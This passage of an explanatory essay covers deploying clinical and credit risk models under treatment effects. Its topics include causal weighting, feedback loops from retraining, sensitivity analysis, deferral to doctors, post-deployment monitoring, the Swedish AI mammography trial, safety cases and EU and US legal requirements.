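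If the model's features include every confounder, a developer can fit an ordinary model with treatment as one of its inputs. This would work in the blood pressure example if the model included the patient's history. If doctors will not have that history when they use the model, the developer can use it during training to weight people by the inverse of their probability of receiving the treatment they got. Each of the 100 people off the drug with a history then counts five times (1/0.2), and each of the 400 without one counts 1.25 times (1/0.8). Their weighted risk is

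$$\frac{100 \times 5 \times 16\% + 400 \times 1.25 \times 6\%}{1{,}000} = 11\%$$

which is the correct risk without the drug. A third approach is to take the drug's effect from randomized trials and fix it in the model.

### Checking a prediction when one outcome is unseen

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, and comparing predictions of untreated risk with the outcomes of people who happened to go untreated can mislead. In the blood pressure example, a correct model predicts an untreated risk of 11%, but the people who went untreated had a risk of 8%, so the model would wrongly appear to overestimate risk.

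Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, developed a check for treatments that last months or years:

1. Choose a plan, such as never starting treatment, and calculate each person's predicted risk under it.
2. Follow each person in the records only until they depart from the plan.
3. Weight those who remain by the inverse of their probability of having followed the plan so far, given their medical history up to that point.
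4. Calculate calibration, AUC and other measures on the weighted data.

In simulations where the three conditions held, this method recovered the true performance, while the shortcut made a perfectly calibrated model look poorly calibrated. When Keogh and van Geloven deliberately broke the conditions, their method became biased too, but less so than the shortcut in 58 of 64 comparisons.

They also tested the method on records of 43,190 Americans waiting for a liver. The outcome was death or removal from the waiting list because of worsening health within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The models ranked patients fairly well by their risk without a transplant (AUC 0.78) but little better than chance by their risk with one (AUC 0.55). An organ allocator needs both predictions, and a single overall AUC would have hidden this difference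 in performance.

### Repeated visits by the same patient

Doctors often reassess a patient after treatment has begun, which can make them count the treatment's benefit twice. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, using British records of 4 million people. Their example is Jane, an invented 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. Three months after she starts blood pressure drugs, it is 120. The table gives her ten-year cardiovascular risk under three models.

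| Model | First visit, no drug | First visit, drug | Second visit, no drug | Second visit, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 15.3% | 17.7% | Not given | Not given |
| Drug effect fixed from outside evidence | 17.3% | 12.8% | 15.0% | 11.1% |
| Same, with pressure before treatment | 17.5% | 13.0% | 17.5% | 13.0% |

The ordinary model makes the drug look harmful, as PREDICT did. The second model corrects this but counts the drug's benefit twice at the second visit. The drug's fixed effect already includes the benefit of lower blood pressure, and the model then subtracts more risk because her pressure is lower. The third model avoids the double counting by continuing to use her blood pressure from before treatment.

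Sperrin and colleagues also covered statins, diet and exercise by building a model in which treatments act through blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index. They took the effects of these three factors from earlier research and a causal graph. Fixing the effects raised the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. Their final model therefore combines an ordinary predictive model for the first visit with a causal one for later changes, and this brought the gap back to 0.1 points. Jane's predicted risk is 16.9% if she changes nothing, 12.6% if she takes statins and 6.2% if she brings all three factors to healthy levels. Clinics have to keep her first-visit measurements to use the model.

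The small gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Most people in the records were young and at low risk, so the average gap would be small even if the model were badly wrong about people like Jane. More importantly, the researchers built the outcomes for this test by applying the same treatment effects they had fixed in the model. The test shows that the model fits if those effects are right, but it doesn't check the effects themselves.

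When they tried Keogh and van Geloven's method instead, the final model appeared miscalibrated. That result is hard to interpret because a few people had very large weights, and the same data gave treatment effects in the wrong direction, which suggests unmeasured confounding. Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge that such models remain difficult to test independently.

### Models that are both readable and causal

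A readable model can still be useless for decisions. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) proposes combining readable models with a causal graph. A developer draws the graph, then fits a small readable model for each variable from only that variable's direct causes. To predict the effect of an intervention, the developer sets one variable and passes the change through the graph, model by model.

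The main test used simulated factory data to predict how much energy each batch of products consumes. Batch size affects both the number of workers and energy use, but the number of workers does not affect energy use. Models trained on all the variables relied on the number of workers anyway. One method produced a short formula containing only productivity and the number of workers. A manager could read this formula easily, but it would predict that changing the batch size has no effect on energy use.

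The table gives the total error as a percentage of total energy use. In the what-if test, every batch had a size of 300.

| Method | Ordinary test, all variables | Ordinary test, causal graph | What-if test, all variables | What-if test, causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.22% | 0.15% | 10.2% | 0.41% |
| Symbolic regression | 0.75% | 0.14% | 42.4% | 0.34% |
| Boosted trees | 3.4% | 3.6% | 11.5% | 0.74% |
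| Random forest | 7.8% | 7.6% | 8.7% | 0.68% |

An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because the additive model trained on all the variables had an error of only 0.22% there. In the what-if test, its error was almost 50 times as large. Using the causal graph fixed this for both black-box and readable models, so the improvement came from the graph. Readable models also let people inspect each step and argue about it.

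Results on four benchmark datasets were much weaker. The median what-if error was about 104% to 109% with the graph and 112% to 116% without it. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 100%, so none of these models was much use for what-if questions.

Zapata Gonzalez also gave the causal models the true graph in every test, and did not test how they perform with a wrong graph or whether people understand them. The study shows what a correct graph can add, but a hospital would have to draw its own, and a missing confounder could make a readable causal model give wrong answers with high confidence.

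### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Suppose the cancer hospital retrains its model after a year. In the new records, 20% of patients with fast-growing tumors survive, so the new model predicts 20% and is perfectly calibrated. The harm therefore no longer appears as a prediction error. Because nobody with a fast-growing tumor receives radiotherapy anymore, the hospital also can't learn from new records that radiotherapy works for these patients.

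Retraining can also undo the benefit of treatment. Suppose the statin clinic treats anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. Treatment lowers the high-risk group's risk from 30% to 15%, so a model retrained without accounting for treatment predicts 15%. The clinic then stops treating the group, and its risk returns to 30%. The next retrained model predicts 30%, and the clinic starts treatment again.

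Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this field, warns that self-fulfilling loops can entrench bias against groups that historically received worse care. If doctors withhold treatment from such a group because its predicted survival is poor, the next dataset will seem to confirm the prediction. The review also notes that users may lose trust in a model when its warnings do not come true, even if they acted on the warnings and prevented the outcome.

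One remedy in the review is a hold-out set, a group of patients who do not receive the treatment the model recommends, so that their outcomes continue to show the risk without treatment. In the statin example, there would be 15 avoidable heart attacks for every 100 high-risk people in the hold-out set, so a hold-out set is hard to justify when doctors already know that a treatment works.

The clinic could instead record who takes statins and retrain a model of untreated risk. This avoids the cycle of starting and stopping, but it still needs overlap between treated and untreated patients. If every high-risk patient takes statins, the new records contain no untreated patients like them. The clinic would then have to keep using older data or rely on treatment effects estimated in trials.

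### People who change their features to get a better score

Applicants can also respond to a model. Under the home-equity rule quoted at the start, an applicant with 22 satisfactory accounts, a credit score of 72 and a debt burden of 50 does not qualify. She would qualify with one more satisfactory account, but opening one would probably do little to help her repay the loan.

Suppose 1,000 people qualify without such tricks and 5% of them default. Another 200 people then qualify by opening an extra account, and 15% of them default. The default rate among approved applicants rises to 6.7%. If the lender responds by requiring 25 accounts, it will also turn away honest applicants with 23.

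Publishing a readable rule makes it easier to game because people can see what to change. Keeping the rule secret gives limited protection, since applicants can learn from one another's results, and it also prevents outsiders from finding errors. A better defense is to use features that influence the outcome. If a lower debt burden makes people more likely to repay, an applicant who pays off debt to improve her score also becomes a safer borrower.

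Causal features do not solve the problem completely, because the effect of changing a feature can depend on how someone changes it. An applicant could pay off a recorded debt with an unrecorded loan from a relative, which would improve her score but not her finances. Sperrin and colleagues' model similarly assumes that two treatments with the same effect on blood pressure prevent the same amount of disease through that effect. People trying to raise a score have a reason to look for changes that violate such assumptions. Causal features also don't prevent people from lying about their income.

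### What sensitivity analysis can repair

No unmeasured confounding is the hardest condition to defend, and *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) notes that observational data alone cannot test it. Sensitivity analysis estimates how much the conclusion would change if the condition failed by a given amount, which gives a range instead of a single estimate.

*Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) uses one method, which assumes that unseen risks differ from observed risks by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. Suppose the analyst in the blood pressure example knows nothing about anyone's history. She sees a risk of 10.5% among the 500 people on the drug and 8% among the 500 people off it. A simple version of the method assumes that the people on the drug would have had a risk between $8\%/\Gamma$ and $8\% \times \Gamma$ without it. It also assumes that the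 people off the drug would have had a risk between $10.5\%/\Gamma$ and $10.5\% \times \Gamma$ with it.

If $\Gamma$ is 1, there is no hidden confounding, and the drug raises risk by 2.5 points. The analyst then increases $\Gamma$ until the range of possible effects includes zero, which happens when

$$\frac{8+8\,\Gamma}{2} = \frac{10.5+10.5/\Gamma}{2}$$

or at about $\Gamma = 1.31$. A fairly weak hidden confounder could therefore explain the apparent harm, so she should not tell anyone to stop taking the drug. In this example the correct value of $\Gamma$ is 1.75, which gives a range from a reduction of 2.75 points to an increase of 8.2. The true effect, a reduction of 2.75 points, is at the very edge of the range.

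But the analyst cannot learn from her data whether 1.75 is the right value. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) explains that she has to assume the confounder's strength. Medical knowledge may suggest a plausible limit, for instance from how strongly known risk factors affect prescribing.

The size of $\Gamma$ also depends on how a method defines it. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (2022) describes a version based on the odds of receiving treatment. In the example, learning that someone has a history of high blood pressure raises those odds from 1 to 4, so the analyst would need a limit of 4 on that scale. Such worst-case limits can be too pessimistic, because one unusual kind of patient may determine them.

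Sensitivity analysis of this kind cannot make up for missing overlap. The cancer hospital had no untreated patients, so there was no observed untreated risk to multiply by $\Gamma$. It also cannot correct an outcome label drawn from billing codes, a poorly chosen estimand, or a change in treatment after the study ended. If a patient's best option stays the same for every plausible $\Gamma$, a doctor can act on the estimate despite some confounding. Otherwise, the hospital needs better data rather than another model fitted to the same records.

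## What other safeguards and evidence does a deployed model need?

Developers inspect a model's curves and draw causal graphs before the model goes into use. A hospital still has to decide what to do with patients unlike any in the training data. It also needs evidence that using the model improves patients' health, and that it still does so after the next update.

### When should a model decline to predict?

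A model can fail safely by passing a case to a person. The usual rule compares two costs. Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1 and a doctor's review costs $c$. If the model gives the outcome a probability of $p$, acting on the likelier answer has an expected cost of $\min(p, 1-p)$. The hospital should therefore refer the patient to a doctor when

$$\min(p, 1-p) > c$$

If $c$ is 0.2, the model refers everyone with a predicted probability between 20% and 80%.

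This rule works only if $p$ is about right. Suppose a logistic regression uses one blood measurement, all its training patients had values between 2 and 8, and the fitted log odds are the value minus 5. A patient with a value of 5 gets a probability of 50% and sees a doctor. A patient with a value of 15 gets 99.995%, so the model decides alone. But that probability comes from extending a straight line far beyond the training data. The value could be a typing error, or the relation could reverse at such levels.

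The hospital therefore needs a separate check on whether the training data contained similar patients. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends giving each machine-learning component its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar. The simplest detector for tabular data flags extreme values, but it can flag too many people. The pneumonia data has 46 features. If they were independent, flagging every patient in the most extreme 1% on any feature would send 37% of ordinary patients to a doctor.

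Novelty detectors can also miss new kinds of cases. The National Academies explain that a neural network learns to represent only what its training task requires, so a new kind of object can look familiar if it differs only in features the task did not require. Developers can test a detector on held-out types of cases, but they cannot check before deployment whether future surprises will resemble those types. Similarly, with tabular data, no detector can detect a new treatment that leaves the recorded features unchanged.

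Referral also takes time. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that when a system must act within milliseconds, nobody can review the case, and the system can only be stopped in some reasonable way. Hospitals and lenders usually have time for review, but they need enough staff to handle the referrals.

### Monitoring for change

*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 90% of the AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lack prospective surveillance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) reports that when hospitals do check a model after deployment, clinicians often do so by hand, at irregular intervals and using average performance.

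Factories have long used control charts to detect when a process goes wrong. In a simple version for a risk model, $p_t$ is the predicted risk of patient number $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. The hospital updates a running total:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + y_t - p_t - k)$$

The allowance $k$ keeps the total near zero while the predictions are right. Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk for everyone and $k$ is 0.05. If the true risk rises to 20%, the total grows by an average of 0.05 per patient and reaches an alarm limit of 5 after about 100 patients. A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection.

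*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) applied a related method to a calculator of the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The monitoring chart raised an alarm for a fixed model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained model stayed well calibrated.

An alarm can also mean that treatment worked, as in the statin example. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Doctors can schedule follow-up appointments for patients at high risk. If the appointments prevent readmissions, a smaller share of the model's flags will turn out to be correct.

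Monitoring can also miss a real problem. If doctors follow up the riskier patients among those the model did not flag, the remaining patients are healthier than the unflagged group as a whole, so the model's negative predictions look more reliable than they are. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring how well the model predicts outcomes under a specified treatment. Hospitals can monitor this accuracy on average, in chosen subgroups or for every kind of patient. Stricter checks can detect a change sooner, but they may raise an alarm about a tiny group for whom the model was never accurate.

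Adjusting for treatment is possible only if some patients of each kind go untreated. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) note in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that hospitals often treat everyone above a fixed score, which rules out the weighting method that Keogh and van Geloven developed. A hospital could pause the program and observe what happens, but its staff would have nothing to do. In a randomized trial, the staff keep working and the hospital can measure the AUC without bias in the control group.

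Control groups are often small, so Chen and colleagues also use the treated patients to compare models. In one part of their method, a treated patient whose estimated risk without the intervention is 30% counts as 0.3 of a patient who would have had the outcome and 0.7 of one who would not. On synthetic and real datasets, their full method identified the better of competing models more reliably than comparing them on the control group alone.

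Some problems can be found quickly, before outcomes are known. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 London screening sites in 2023, with a cut-off score chosen from 2016 data. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC was as high as before, so the fault was in the cut-off. The researchers raised the cut-off after about two weeks, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Missed cancers take much longer to count. Screening found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the silent test, and the retrospective part of the study needed 39 months of follow-up.

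### When an update makes things worse for some patients

Retraining can correct a drifting model, but an update can also harm patients while overall accuracy improves. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated an update on 78,475 emergency visits. The old model used triage records and vital signs, and the new one added laboratory results, which some patients did not yet have three hours after arrival. For comparison, they also retrained the model on the old features alone.

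Each model listed the 20% of patients most likely to need admission. The updated model's list included more of the patients who were later admitted, but only 4.2% of those without laboratory results, compared with 18.8% for the ordinary retraining. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. Patients with worrying test results had displaced untested patients. The untested patients were less sick on average, but a seriously ill patient whose tests were late could drop off the list with no change in their condition.

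This happened with both linear models and boosted trees, even though the update's measured calibration for untested patients was better. Siddappa and colleagues mostly fixed it by reserving for untested patients the same share of the list that the retrained model had given them, which barely lowered the overall catch rate. The study used past records, so it does not show that such an update has harmed anyone.

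### Can good outcomes justify a black box?

Some philosophers and physicians argue that medicine should judge a model by its results, as it judges a drug. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilizes mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. On this view, interpretability matters only if it leads to better results, and a hospital puts patients at risk if it gives up accuracy for interpretability without evidence that results will improve.

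I find this argument persuasive, but it requires more evidence than most black boxes have. A high AUC is not evidence of better outcomes. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, show that evaluations without data on the intervention estimate nothing meaningful, depend on strong assumptions or give only a best case. The argument therefore supports black boxes that have done well in trials that test the model and its users together. Such a trial also answers the objection that doctors might get better results from a less accurate model they understand, because it can compare the two models directly.

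The comparison with drugs is imperfect because aspirin is always the same molecule, while developers update their models and hospitals change the data that go into them.

### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest tests of a black box so far. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them.

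| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. They were the trial's main outcome because screening is partly meant to prevent them. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that standard.

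The improvement in detection was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional 80 or so cancers would therefore have surfaced later or never caused symptoms. Earlier detection may save lives, but it also leads to needless treatment when the cancer is harmless, and these results don't include deaths.

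Even so, the trial supports the argument from outcomes. Radiologists using the AI found more cancers, raised no more false alarms and did less reading, and nobody needed to know how the network reached its scores. The trial also tested how the radiologists reacted to the AI, which accuracy tests don't measure.

A trial cannot establish that the AI is safe for every small group. If 300 women in a trial have a rare condition and none of them suffers a certain harm, the true rate of that harm could still be 1%. The retrospective study by Kelly and colleagues included 115,973 women, but among the 1,132 of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity could have been anywhere from equal to the first reader's to 16 percentage points lower.

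The trial also tested only version 1.7 of the software, Transpara. Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's main results came out. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. But of 200 interval cancers, 23 gained the highest score and 24 lost it. The update looks like an improvement overall, but only a new trial could show how it affects interval cancers when radiologists use it.

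### Evaluating a model that keeps changing

Hospitals can't run a large trial for every update. When a fixed rule decides who gets treatment, they can use a regression discontinuity design instead. If a clinic refers everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10% to a prevention program, patients just above and just below 10% should be nearly alike except for the referral. Comparing them estimates the effect of referral at that level of risk, $r$:

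$$\beta(r) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid R = r]$$

Here $R$ is the predicted risk, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are a patient's outcomes with and without referral.

The standard design assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient. Updating the model on earlier patients' outcomes breaks this assumption because it changes later patients' scores. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues calculate what each patient's score would have been under every version of the model and threshold, then compare patients whose sets of scores are similar. Updates can even help by letting the clinic compare similar patients with and without the program. For example, a patient with a 12% risk gets a referral while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%.

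In one simulation of 3,000 patients, the clinic raised its threshold from 10% to about 18% to keep referrals at 30%. The method estimated that referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points, and the true figure was 24.7. It was less accurate when the model itself changed, estimating an effect of 13.2 points on a different outcome when the true effect was 9.0.

The method still needs to be tested in a real clinic. It fails if doctors adjust a patient's data to get them over the threshold. Frequent updates can also fit a model to noise. Because the method averages over everyone near the threshold, it could miss harm to a subgroup, such as patients with asthma.

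### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Engineers combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a specified use. Each claim in the case needs evidence and an argument showing how that evidence supports it. The National Academies consider a system safe when its risk, which combines the frequency and severity of harm, falls below a level that society tolerates.

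The National Academies expect interpretability to matter more in safety cases for machine learning than for ordinary software, because traditional code checks may not be enough. They want developers to show that a component has not learned shortcuts, using explanations and tests that alter irrelevant inputs. A separate team should collect its own test data. Vehicles and robots are among their main examples, but a hospital could build a similar case for a pneumonia model that helps decide whom to treat at home:

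| Claim | Evidence | What the hospital still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no dangerous pattern | Doctors read every curve | They would recognize one |
| Predictions describe risk at home | A causal graph and outcomes of patients treated at home | The records include every important confounder |
| Unusual patients see a doctor | Tests of the novelty detector | Future surprises resemble the test cases |
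| Patients do at least as well as before | A randomized trial | The model and usual care stay the same |
| Staff will notice a decline | Control charts adjusted for treatment | Outcomes arrive soon enough to act on |

Interpretability supports the first claim, and causal assumptions support the second. A hospital using a black box could test directly for specific hazards instead of reading curves, but it would then need stronger evidence elsewhere. By filling in the last column, the hospital also establishes when to reopen the case, for example after a software update or a new treatment guideline.

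The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components do not meet safety-critical standards, because they give little weight to rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. A model that advises a doctor may not need to meet the standard for flight controls, but someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and they can't determine that from accuracy figures.

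### What the law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The article does not require a model whose decision rule people can read, and it does not specify how much transparency is enough.

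Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. In experiments, people are poor at catching a model's errors, so the power to override a model does not guarantee that they will use it well. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into certain regulated products.

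American law on clinical decision support comes closer to rewarding interpretability. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. The FDA's guidance recommends a plain-language description of the algorithm's logic, data and validation. Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption can still be sold as a regulated device. The exemption excludes software that analyzes medical images, so a mammography system is regulated as a device no matter how well its recommendations are explained.

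Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give rejected credit applicants the specific principal reasons for the rejection or tell them that they can ask for them. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can therefore legally use a black box if it can identify those factors correctly. It can read each factor's contribution directly from an additive model, but for a black box it has to rely on a method such as SHAP, whose ranking of income and debt ratio can reverse when the lender retrains the model.
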